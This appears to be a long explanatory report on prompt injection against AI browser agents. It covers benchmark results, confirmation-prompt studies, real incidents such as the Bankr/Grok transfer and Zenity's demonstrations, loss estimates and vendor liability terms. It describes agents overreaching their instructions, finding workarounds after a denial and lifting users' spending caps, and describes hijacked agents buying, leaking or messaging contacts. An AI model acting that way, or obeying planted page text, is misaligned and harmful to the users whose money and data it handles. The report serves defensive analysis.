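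The exceptions are more informative. With SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, the original pop-ups succeeded in 15.9% of runs for one type of agent and 24.3% for the other. After the attacker adapted, those rates rose to 80.6% and 78.3%. With a method that shows the agent examples of safe behaviour, adapting the attack raised the success rate against one type of agent from 36.9% to 69.8%. These results fit Nasr and colleagues' findings, but the agents tested here were weak.

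Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all the original attacks but wrongly flagged between 39% and 77% of similar, harmless pop-ups. Few people would keep using a browser that flagged so many ordinary notices.

The adapted pop-ups also worked on two larger models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Neither model is as capable as those in the leading commercial browsers, so the study is poor evidence about Claude for Chrome or ChatGPT. It is better evidence about web agents that are built on small models and rely on an added detector for safety.

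### The vendors' own scores

AI companies publish safety results for each major model in a system card. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and has since followed it with Opus 5.5.

That is the best browser result so far, but the true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of all comparable scenarios, a test of this size would have about a 5% chance of finding none. The strength of the result also depends on how many attempts the attacker had in each scenario and which safeguards were on.

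An earlier browser test by Anthropic shows how much those details matter. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, and the browser extension's improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4%. These are shares of all attempts, so 1.4% means an average of 1.4 successes per environment. The attacker might have succeeded about once in nearly every environment or many times in a few, which would be very different results for customers.

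OpenAI's latest score has a similar problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over every attempt by OpenAI's automated attackers. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The test covers instructions in outside material generally, not just in web pages, and OpenAI's description of it doesn't mention any product safeguards. The company has also retired two older injection tests because recent models score too well for the tests to be useful.

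Google's nearest equivalent is a result of less than 1% on attacks from Gray Swan's competition. Kurakin and colleagues say the figure comes from Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Like OpenAI's score, it isn't specific to browsers. The swarm's success against the same model shows how much a score can depend on the attacker.

On Gray Swan's shared benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, which favours its own model, but an outside company designed the benchmark. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the 97% resistance that OpenAI reported on some of its own tests, because an attack that succeeds 3% of the time would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts.

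Independent tests of finished products are scarcer. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a browser. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), BrainAI Pro's summary of OpenAI's own account, reports that the center's demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is evidence for both sides, since the protections failed badly but OpenAI repaired them quickly. LayerX tested six products more recently, in June, but that was before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models with these better scores. LayerX also used only one attack, so its test can't give a general success rate.

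### What would settle the dispute

A convincing test would have independent researchers attack current commercial AI browsers with every safeguard on. Using test accounts, they would try to do what criminals want to do, such as make payments and reset passwords. They would know how the defences worked, use the strongest attacking models available and make thousands of attempts. They would report the share of scenarios in which an attack had succeeded after a given number of attempts, and how many ordinary tasks the browser still completed.

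If that share levelled off at a low figure and stayed low when the researchers tried a stronger attacker, the vendors would have good evidence for their view. If it kept rising, as it did for Gemini 4 Argon, or jumped with each new generation of attackers, the sceptics would be right that an agent with access to valuable accounts needs limits outside the model.

Even the best test result wouldn't prove that a browser was secure because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, someone else might still break a defence that the testers couldn't. But vendors claim only that attacks will become too expensive to be worthwhile, and researchers can test that claim by recording what each success costs. Kurakin and colleagues limited their attackers by number of attempts, not by money, as did Zhang and colleagues. Researchers still need to work out whether breaking the 34 scenarios that the swarm broke would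 have cost a criminal a few dollars each or several thousand.

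## Whether asking the user to confirm makes an AI browser safe

Every approach to securing AI browsers leaves some decisions to users. Sceptics tell them to keep agents away from important accounts, vendors tell them to check important actions, and SPIDES prompts them for approval whenever an action fails its tests. Google's help page for Chrome's agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, goes further and states that users are responsible for what the agent does, including mistakes and unexpected purchases.

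Asking the user to approve an action before the agent takes it could in principle stop a hijacked agent from doing harm, because the attacker would have to fool a person as well as a model. In studies so far, people stop a fair share of unwanted actions this way but approve too many for confirmation to be the main protection.

### When the agent asks

The table compares four products. It draws on Google's help page, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The Comet row comes from ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, a secondhand summary of changes from November 2025.

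| Product | Asks before | Leaves to the user or refuses | What the user can relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Starting a task, sending messages, submitting forms, opening sensitive financial or health sites | Final payments, accepting terms of service, creating accounts | Requests to sign in, for chosen sites |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Opening a new website, confirming a booking, making a payment | Entering passwords | Website requests, but not requests about important actions |
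| Claude in Chrome | Each action or a whole plan, in manual mode; entering sensitive data, in every mode | Purchases, creating accounts, permanent deletions | Most requests |
| Comet | Signing in, making a purchase | Nothing listed | Whether it needs permission to browse each time |

Google's promises are weaker than the table suggests. When auto browse launched, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy button themselves. But Google's help page says only that Gemini "may" leave the final payment to the user, and it lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes.

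*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two kinds of confirmation. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, ordinary code checks the address against a list and triggers a confirmation request, which makes this check a hard limit. Before a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which depends at least partly on a model detecting that the agent is about to take such an action. Google is still working on how accurately the agent recognises these moments.

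Anthropic's list of prohibited actions raises a similar doubt, because at least part of it relies on the model's training. The list bars the agent from following instructions in emails or web content, which is what a successful prompt injection makes it do, and ordinary code could not enforce that rule.

The content of the request matters too. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app shows the user what sensitive information it is about to share, where the information will go and why. It asks immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Asking at that point is sensible because someone who approves a task at the start can't know what instructions the agent will later read in a stranger's comment.

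Users can switch off many of the other requests for confirmation. ChatGPT's cloud browser normally asks before it visits a new site, but the user can let a model review the address instead, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Claude in Chrome has a manual mode, an automatic mode and a mode that skips approvals. In automatic mode, the default in the side panel that runs Anthropic's Cowork agent, Claude reviews its own actions and asks the user only occasionally, so most decisions rely on the model's training instead of the user's approval. Anthropic still suggests manual approval for work involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

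### Approving by habit

People tend to stop reading permission requests after seeing many harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company's best data come from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, where users approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, as the company acknowledges, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

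A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The website Hyrax, summarising Anthropic's results, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic review the default. A classifier that does well on a fixed set of commands may also do much worse against an adaptive attacker. The human results are still worrying, especially since people who use a coding agent probably understand commands better than most people.

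Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they would rather do the job another way, which has little to do with safety.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who were more like the customers of an AI browser. They lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions in the simulation. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for. Every permission request described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

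Yan compared three designs, each with a different group. The first group approved or denied every action. For the second, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

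| Design | Participants | Average requests per person | Overreach requests approved | All overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Fewer requests didn't make people stricter. Those who saw all 18 requests spent about 8 seconds on each, and those who saw ten spent about 12 (calculated from Yan's average times), yet the second group approved slightly more overreach. That difference may be chance. The poor result for users' own rules is more certain, at least when compared with approving every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the request. No task required private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked overreach without interfering with any task. Participants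 couldn't have known this in advance, and only 10 of 35 chose that rule.

Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs. A vendor therefore can't judge its confirmations by asking customers whether they feel safe.

The study had no attacker, and the participants weren't risking their own money or data. Some approvals were reasonable. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the agent ring the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might welcome. Yan's results show how often people let an agent exceed its instructions when the extra action looks helpful. A clever attacker would try to make an action look helpful, but a clumsy one might ask for something most people would refuse.

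These problems predate AI agents. Yan cites a 2008 study of how long it takes to read privacy policies, a 2012 study of how people overlook or misunderstand Android permissions, and research from 2011 and 2015 on security warnings, including those that browsers show for insecure connections. The research on warnings found that a warning needs to match how non-experts understand the danger. This is harder to achieve with an agent's confirmation requests, because they can concern anything a person does online.

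### Requests that don't match the action

Reading an approval request carefully helps only if the request describes what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains.

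A browser can hide effects in the same way. Ana learns very little from the prompt "Click Continue" if the button accepts a subscription. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites research in which a person approves a summary that differs from what the agent then runs, and studies a worse case in which no person sees the request. Many websites have a consent screen where the account holder can give another service access. A hijacked browser agent can press the approval button itself. The website then records consent from the user's logged-in session, even though the user never saw the request.

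People also have trouble spotting errors that leave no visible trace. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The researchers recorded their actions and where they looked. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they made only generic checks or misread the evidence. Checking code differs from checking a hotel booking, but the demonstrations in which Comet stole secrets while giving the user a harmless answer exploited the same weakness.

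### Harm that never triggers a request

A vendor has to decide which actions are important enough to need the user's confirmation, and an attacker can use the rest. In Zenity's Amazon demonstration, Atlas had changed the delivery address and filled the basket before OpenAI's controls stopped it. If the attack had ended there, the customer might later have approved an ordinary purchase without noticing that it was going to the attacker's address. They would have a chance to notice if the browser asked them to confirm the address change, or showed the address when asking them to approve the purchase. Google's list of actions that require confirmation includes "modifying your data", which ought to cover a change of address.

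Approving a plan can leave a similar gap. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity's attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks before acting. In Anthropic's classic side panel, the user approves a plan listing the websites and the general approach, and Claude then works independently within it, except for certain sensitive steps. An agent with permission to summarise Gmail can therefore encounter the attacker's email without leaving the approved plan, which may explain why the attack worked. Anthropic has since added a side panel in which manual mode asks before each action.

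In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants complained about agents that stayed within the workspace they were allowed to use but did more there than anyone had asked.

Watching the agent could catch some of this. Google calls monitoring the most important way for users to protect themselves, and Chrome lists each step in a work log that they can follow. But people delegate chores so that they don't have to watch them. Chrome lets users visit other sites while the agent works, and ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after they close the computer. It waits for an answer before an important action, but nobody is watching the steps in between.

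### A request at the point of payment

The case for confirmations is stronger when they are rare and specific. Yan's participants who had to approve every action were selective, letting through 94% of the required actions but 40% of the overreach. They also distinguished between kinds of overreach, and only 7 of 34 allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. This selectivity makes confirmation useful behind other defences, particularly before a payment that would be hard to reverse.

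The Amazon demonstration also gives vendors some support. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the purchase after the attacker had hijacked the agent, so a control at the last step worked when earlier ones had failed. The researchers then got around it by using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.

OpenAI's restriction, as SecurityWeek describes it, kept Atlas from clicking the final purchase button. Atlas could still get the same result by typing a message to another company's assistant. If Amazon had asked for confirmation before charging the card, that would have covered both routes, provided the agent couldn't answer the request itself. The researchers steered Atlas to this workaround, but other agents might find one on their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another way after someone denies a request.

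### Interruptions and autonomy

A browser that asked the user to confirm everything would be tiresome and, if Anthropic's results carry over, less safe as the day went on, but one that seldom asked would leave more decisions to the model. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, especially between the academic and commercial systems.

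Zverev and colleagues measured the trade-off for their system, SPIDES, and its rivals. Counting requests alone would have been unfair, because a system can ask rarely simply by protecting less. SOPGuard, for instance, seldom asked but let many attacks through. The researchers therefore made every system ask whenever an action might break the same security rules, and calculated

completion rate at *k* = ordinary tasks completed with at most *k* approvals ÷ all ordinary tasks

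With up to eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or Untrusted Content Masking on all five models. It did better than SOPGuard because of its placeholders. SOPGuard's agent sees every review and private detail on the page, so under the stricter rules it needs approval for nearly every important action afterwards.

Eight approvals for one task is a lot. Even at SPIDES's usual average of 1.84 per task, someone who used all 20 daily tasks on Google's cheaper plan would answer about 37 requests a day.

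SPIDES's perfect security score also assumes that the user never approves an attack. If users approved 40% of the attacker's requests, as Yan's participants did with overreach, an attack that needed one approval would succeed 40% of the time. One that needed two would succeed 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), if the decisions were independent. The 40% comes from a different kind of test, so this only illustrates how much the score could depend on the user.

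Yan suggests ways to ask less often. After a user has repeatedly approved messages to one recipient, the browser could offer a rule allowing that recipient while still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown in which the user can cancel. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives a reason for caution about the first idea, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving. A browser that automatically made rules from such approvals would turn them into permanent permissions, though Yan's version at least has the user confirm the new rule.

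### What an approval shows about intent

Suppose Ana's agent reaches the supermarket checkout with twelve pineapples in the basket and asks, "Complete your order?" If she says yes, that shows she wanted to buy groceries, but it is almost no evidence that she accepted the pineapples. If the request lists every item, the total and the delivery address, her yes is fairly good evidence that she accepted them. She may still have skimmed the list, though, and her yes wouldn't show that adding the pineapples was her idea.

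The evidence is weaker when Ana approved a plan at the start or told the browser always to allow the site. Either choice shows that she was willing to delegate, but she made it before anyone knew what the stranger's comment would say. If the agent could have pressed the button itself, a record of the click doesn't show that she decided anything.

For an approval to be good evidence of what a user intended, the browser's own code should display the action's details, accept an answer only from the user, and carry out exactly what it displayed. It should also keep a copy of the confirmation request, because a log entry reading "user approved" can't settle a dispute about what the user saw. Even a perfect record would cover only the final action, not the steps that led to it. The law may also give the click more or less weight than it deserves as evidence.

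## How much harm has occurred and what "secure enough" would mean

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, using accounts they controlled. Their work shows what a criminal could do to an AI browser, but not how often criminals try or how much they steal. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a consumer losing money or data because someone hijacked their AI browser. But criminals have stolen money through at least one other kind of AI agent, and people have planted thousands of instructions for AI systems on the public web.

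### What people plant on web pages

The best count of web pages containing prompt injections comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They used software to search 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject, which left 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million.

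Very few of these pages were designed to steal anything. The researchers found 15,387 injections in all, including those from additional searches of internet-connected servers. More than half were meant to make AI systems produce junk, and about 4,100 were meant to stop them from reusing personal details or copyrighted text. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract secret information, and nine of those targeted the model's standing instructions.

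Injections like the stranger's comment on Ana's recipe are especially rare. Site operators planted about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites. Injections in comments and other user posts appeared on just 127 pages, or roughly one page in 9 million.

Google reported similar results in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, but most of those looked like experiments or pranks. Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from a very small number.

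Both scans have the same big gap because Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and contains no private emails or calendar invitations. Zenity's demonstrations started in those places, and a criminal who wanted to reach Ana's agent would probably email her rather than wait for it to visit an obscure blog. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, an innocent page. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and add that their method misses instructions in images, in unfamiliar wording and in most languages other than English.

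Web scans can miss instructions planted for AI agents, as a case from December 2026 shows. A developer found such instructions in error messages returned by Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages asked for the computer's login name, its public internet address and the instructions the agent was working under. Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop using them. There is no sign that any agent complied. In the developer's tests, the instructions appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying text, so an ordinary web crawler would never have received them.

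Security companies can see some of what the archives miss. In March 2026, Unit 42 described 12 cases from its own monitoring. One injection tried to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and others tried to make it buy running shoes, make a donation or take out a subscription. About 6% of the injections Unit 42 detected were meant to trigger unauthorised payments, compared with 29% meant only to produce irrelevant output. But Unit 42 could see only the planted instructions, not whether any agent followed them, and its parent company sells protection against these attacks.

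Another security company, Forcepoint, found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Perplexity's data for BrowseSafe++ is closer to what AI browsers encounter, because it came from pages that a browser agent had visited. The panel of AI models classified about 58,000 of the flagged pages as containing an attack. That count doesn't show how common attacks are, and most of them could be the same junk and self-promotion that the other researchers found. Still, it is good evidence that agents sometimes encounter prompt injections outside a laboratory.

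### Thefts, leaks and near misses

The clearest theft through a hijacked agent was a cryptocurrency theft in May 2026. Bankr, a trading service, lets people move money by instructing an AI bot in plain language, including in posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and xAI's chatbot Grok had one. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that an attacker used a post to get Grok to reply with a transfer command. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order and transferred about $200,000 in tokens. The attacker's side later returned 80% of the money.

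Bankr had once blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies, but its developers failed to carry this hard limit over into the latest version.

Later that month, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) put the loss at $170,000 or more, and Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reported that Bankr promised to reimburse everyone. The attack has not been confirmed as a prompt injection. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the link between Grok and Bankr's bot. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, attributes that explanation to a reply from the bot itself, which is weak evidence. One victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggests that the attacker may have obtained the wallets' secret keys some other way.

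Neither theft involved an AI browser, but they suggest that criminals will go to the trouble of hijacking an agent when it can send them a lot of money quickly.

Another case came closer to an ordinary computer user. Forever Security says it found a file of planted instructions in a customer's downloads folder and stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file was written to make coding agents install malware and steal the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company suspects a browser saved the file from a compromised website but couldn't confirm this.

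Some real leaks involve no attacker. In October 2026, an AI agent called Grok Bot exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending to his colleagues on Slack. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, explains that the company's agents had been sharing one cloud computer. Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented this leak.

Incident databases often blur these distinctions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to sort news stories about AI. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks*, one of its entries, describes a flaw that researchers had found and names no victim. The software still classed the flaw as an "AI incident", its label for harm that has already happened. It classed some articles about the same flaw as incidents and others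 only as hazards. A count of such entries is therefore partly a count of press coverage of security research.

### Why there may be losses nobody has recorded

The simplest explanation for the lack of confirmed losses is that few criminals have tried. Google argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that hijacking an AI system used to be difficult and often achieved little because the system couldn't reliably carry out the harmful action. Agents that act in people's accounts are also still mostly limited to paying subscribers, while ordinary phishing still works and can reach anyone with an email address.

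Some losses may also have gone unrecognised, because a hijacked agent looks like the customer to a shop or bank. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) relays an Axios report that leading American banks have found unapproved agents inside customers' accounts, sometimes acting independently of their instructions. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue.

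The customer may be no better informed. Suppose Ana finds a charge she doesn't recognise three weeks after her agent read a malicious comment. She will probably tell her bank that her card details were stolen, and the bank will record card fraud. To connect the charge to the comment, someone would need the agent's history and a copy of the page as it was when the agent read it. The vendor is most likely to have the history, but no vendor appears to publish how many customers have had their agents hijacked.

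However, if criminals were emptying thousands of bank accounts through AI browsers, somebody would very likely have noticed that the victims had a product in common. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against large-scale theft so far. It is weak evidence against occasional small losses, and even weaker evidence against data theft, because victims may never notice it.

### A rough estimate of the losses

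Without real loss figures, the best anyone can do is multiply plausible guesses:

annual loss = users × pages read per user × share of pages attacked × success rate × loss per success

Suppose 20 million people use browser agents, and each agent reads 1,000 pages a year, or 20 billion pages altogether. If one page in a million carries an attack, agents will read 20,000 pages that carry one. If 1% of those attacks succeed and each success costs $500, there will be 200 hijacks and $100,000 in losses a year.

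Only the share of pages attacked differs between the table's rows. The middle row uses the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found injections in Common Crawl, as if every one had been an attempt to steal.

| Share of pages attacked | Attacked pages read | Hijacks a year | Losses a year | Average loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 200 | $100,000 | Half a cent |
| 8 in a million | 160,000 | 1,600 | $800,000 | 4 cents |
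| 1 in 1,000 | 20 million | 200,000 | $100 million | $5 |

The 1% success rate is reasonable for current attacks, since the real attacks that Chen and colleagues replayed achieved the attackers' goals on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. A skilled attacker who practised first could do much better. The $500 is a guess, and a dollar figure leaves out the harm of having private emails stolen.

The share of pages attacked is by far the most uncertain number, because it depends on what criminals choose to do, and they have more reason to attack as more people use agents. With these assumptions, a planted page earns the attacker an average of $5 each time an agent reads it (1% of $500). If the attack costs $10,000 to develop, it breaks even after 2,000 readings. The page needs 200,000 visitors to break even if one in 100 uses an agent, but only 10,000 if one in five does, so far more pages become worth attacking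 as agent use grows.

Losses could therefore grow much faster than the number of users. If the number of users doubled and the share of pages attacked doubled with it, losses would quadruple. A vendor's nearly spotless record with a few million customers doesn't show that the record will last with 100 million.

### When one attack works on everyone

The same average success rate can also produce different patterns of loss. At 1%, every attack might have a small chance of working against each user, so a few people are harmed each week. Or 99 attacks in 100 might fail everywhere, while the other one works on nearly every copy of the product.

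Suppose an attack of the second kind reaches 5% of the 20 million users before the vendor stops it, and each of those million people loses $500. The total loss is $500 million. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 50 each year, the average loss is $10 million a year, or 50 cents per user. In most years the product would have no such losses, but a single attack would cost as much as five years of losses in the table's worst row.

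Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, also reports that LayerX's single page worked on all six products the company tested. An attack can also spread. In Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration, Atlas sent each contact a message asking them to sign up for the same newsletter, according to Gulf News. A contact who asked an agent to sign up could become the next victim.

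Vendors can limit the damage if they notice a problem quickly and either update every copy or switch the agent off. Of the five companies whose products Zenity attacked, only Google patched every flaw reported to it, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026).

### Rival standards for "secure enough"

People who disagree about whether AI browsers are secure enough often have different standards in mind. OpenAI's stated goal is an agent that users can trust like a security-aware colleague, which suggests that an agent should be no easier to fool than a careful person. Researchers could test this by giving people and agents the same emails and web pages. But an agent that matched a careful person on each page could still cause greater losses, because it might read many more pages and all its copies share the same weaknesses. Its mistakes would also add to the user's own. A fairer test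 would compare what people lose with and without an agent, which would also credit the agent for spotting fake shops that would have fooled its user.

A second standard accepts some losses, provided they are no worse than those from phishing or card fraud. The phishing comparison is difficult because many larger frauds also begin with a deceptive message but are recorded under another heading, such as investment fraud. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing, with reported losses of about $70 million. Losses from all crimes reported to the center that year were $16.6 billion. Losses of $100 million from AI browsers would exceed the phishing figure but be less than 1% of the total, so the result would depend on which figure a vendor chose.

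Card fraud is a clearer benchmark, but it may be too lenient. Fraud accounts for about 0.03% of the value of card payments in Europe, according to the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority. For someone who spends €15,000 a year by card, that is about €4.50, close to the $5 per user in the table's worst row, where one page in 1,000 carries an attack. By this standard, AI browsers would be roughly acceptable even at that rate of attack. But card fraud is tolerable largely because cardholders usually get their money back, and a refund can't undo the theft of someone's emails. An average also doesn't measure the chance of a $500 million loss in one week.

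Sceptics would prefer a guarantee, at least for actions that could do serious harm. OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes such guarantees "challenging". That is true of guaranteeing that nobody will ever fool the model, but it is more realistic to guarantee limits on what a fooled model can do. For example, a bank could refuse to let any agent pay a new recipient, however convincing the request.

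A spending limit has to be set somewhere the agent can't change it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine of them bypassed users' policies and lifted their spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A cap enforced by the bank would be safer, but a bank that can't tell an agent's purchases from the customer's own would have to apply the cap to both.

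A different standard for each task makes more sense. An agent that compares hotel prices while signed out can do little harm, so resisting most attacks is good enough. For shopping, the card-fraud standard is reasonable if the shop delivers only to addresses the user has already saved and the bank enforces a modest monthly limit. The agent will still sometimes buy things the user didn't want, but the loss is small and the user can usually return the goods. Banking and medical records need the guarantee, because one failure can be ruinous or impossible to undo.

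The security standard for an agent should depend on what it could access, not on how innocent the request sounds. Many users seem to consider email access less risky than financial access. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a Menlo survey in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email but only 20% to their financial accounts. Yet Zenity's attack on Claude showed that access to email can be enough to take over other accounts. An agent that can read someone's inbox should therefore meet the same standard as one that can use their bank account.

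## The case that users and employers bear the loss

When a hijacked agent spends money or gives away data, the vendors' contracts leave almost all of the loss with the customer. A serious argument for this is that people who delegate a task usually answer for the result. But vendors wrote these contracts to protect themselves, and consumer law overrides parts of them.

### What customers agree to

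Vendors' terms now deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do for them, including purchases. The clause doesn't name browser agents but is broad enough to include them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning whatever the service does on their behalf. Microsoft's Copilot terms of use (2025) make users "solely responsible" for the agent's actions and the consequences. Google takes a similar position on its help page for auto browse, which is guidance rather than a contract, and adds that Chrome's safeguards aren't meant to replace the user's own monitoring.

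None of these clauses makes an exception for a hijacked agent.

The table compares the details and also draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company's general contract for consumers outside Europe, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses.

| Terms | In effect from | What the customer must check | Most the vendor will pay | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | January 2026 (agent clause updated November) | The agent's actions and messages, and the accounts it uses | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out; no class actions |
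| Anthropic, consumers | October 2025 | The accuracy of the agent's actions | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | California courts |
| Microsoft, Copilot consumers | October 2025 | Copilot's information, before acting on it | No figure in the Copilot terms | Arbitration for Americans; no class actions |
| Anthropic, businesses | When the customer accepts | Whether the output suits its purpose | 12 months' fees, except under indemnities | Arbitration; no class actions |

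The caps are low compared with the losses an agent can cause. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year and loses $5,000 could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Both companies supply their services "as is", and OpenAI declines to promise that users' content will be secure. Microsoft's terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", a line the company has since called outdated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*.

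Anthropic and Microsoft also require users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's losses and legal fees, for claims arising from their use of the service. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and other organisations. Suppose a hijacked agent sends a phishing message to everyone in Ana's contacts, as Atlas did in Zenity's demonstration, and a friend who loses money sues the vendor. If the vendor is Anthropic or Microsoft, the clause, read literally, could make Ana pay for the vendor's defence as well as her own.

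### The argument for leaving the loss with the user

Users decide whether an agent compares recipes or pays the mortgage, which accounts it can use, and how often it must ask before acting. If the vendor paid for every loss, users would have less reason to keep the agent out of their bank accounts or to read the total before approving an order.

The vendor often can't tell how much a user could lose. A student and an accountant may pay the same $20 a month, but the accountant's inbox contains hundreds of clients' tax records. If the vendor had to cover all their losses, it would probably raise the price for both, so the student would pay for some of the accountant's risk. It might instead stop the agent from opening email at all, which would make it less useful to both.

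Unlimited liability would also be hardest on small companies. One attack that works on every copy of a product could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Google could survive that, but a start-up would probably go bankrupt, and its customers would recover little of their money. If only the largest companies could bear the risk, they would face less competition. People willing to accept some risk for a useful assistant might not get one.

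This is a good argument for holding users responsible for their own choices. It's less convincing when an attacker hijacks the browser, because Ana's choices mostly affect how much the attacker can steal, not whether planted text can redirect the model.

The vendor also has some idea of what the user could lose. Chrome already checks addresses against a list of sensitive sites, so Google can tell when an agent is about to open a bank's website, even if it doesn't know the account balance.

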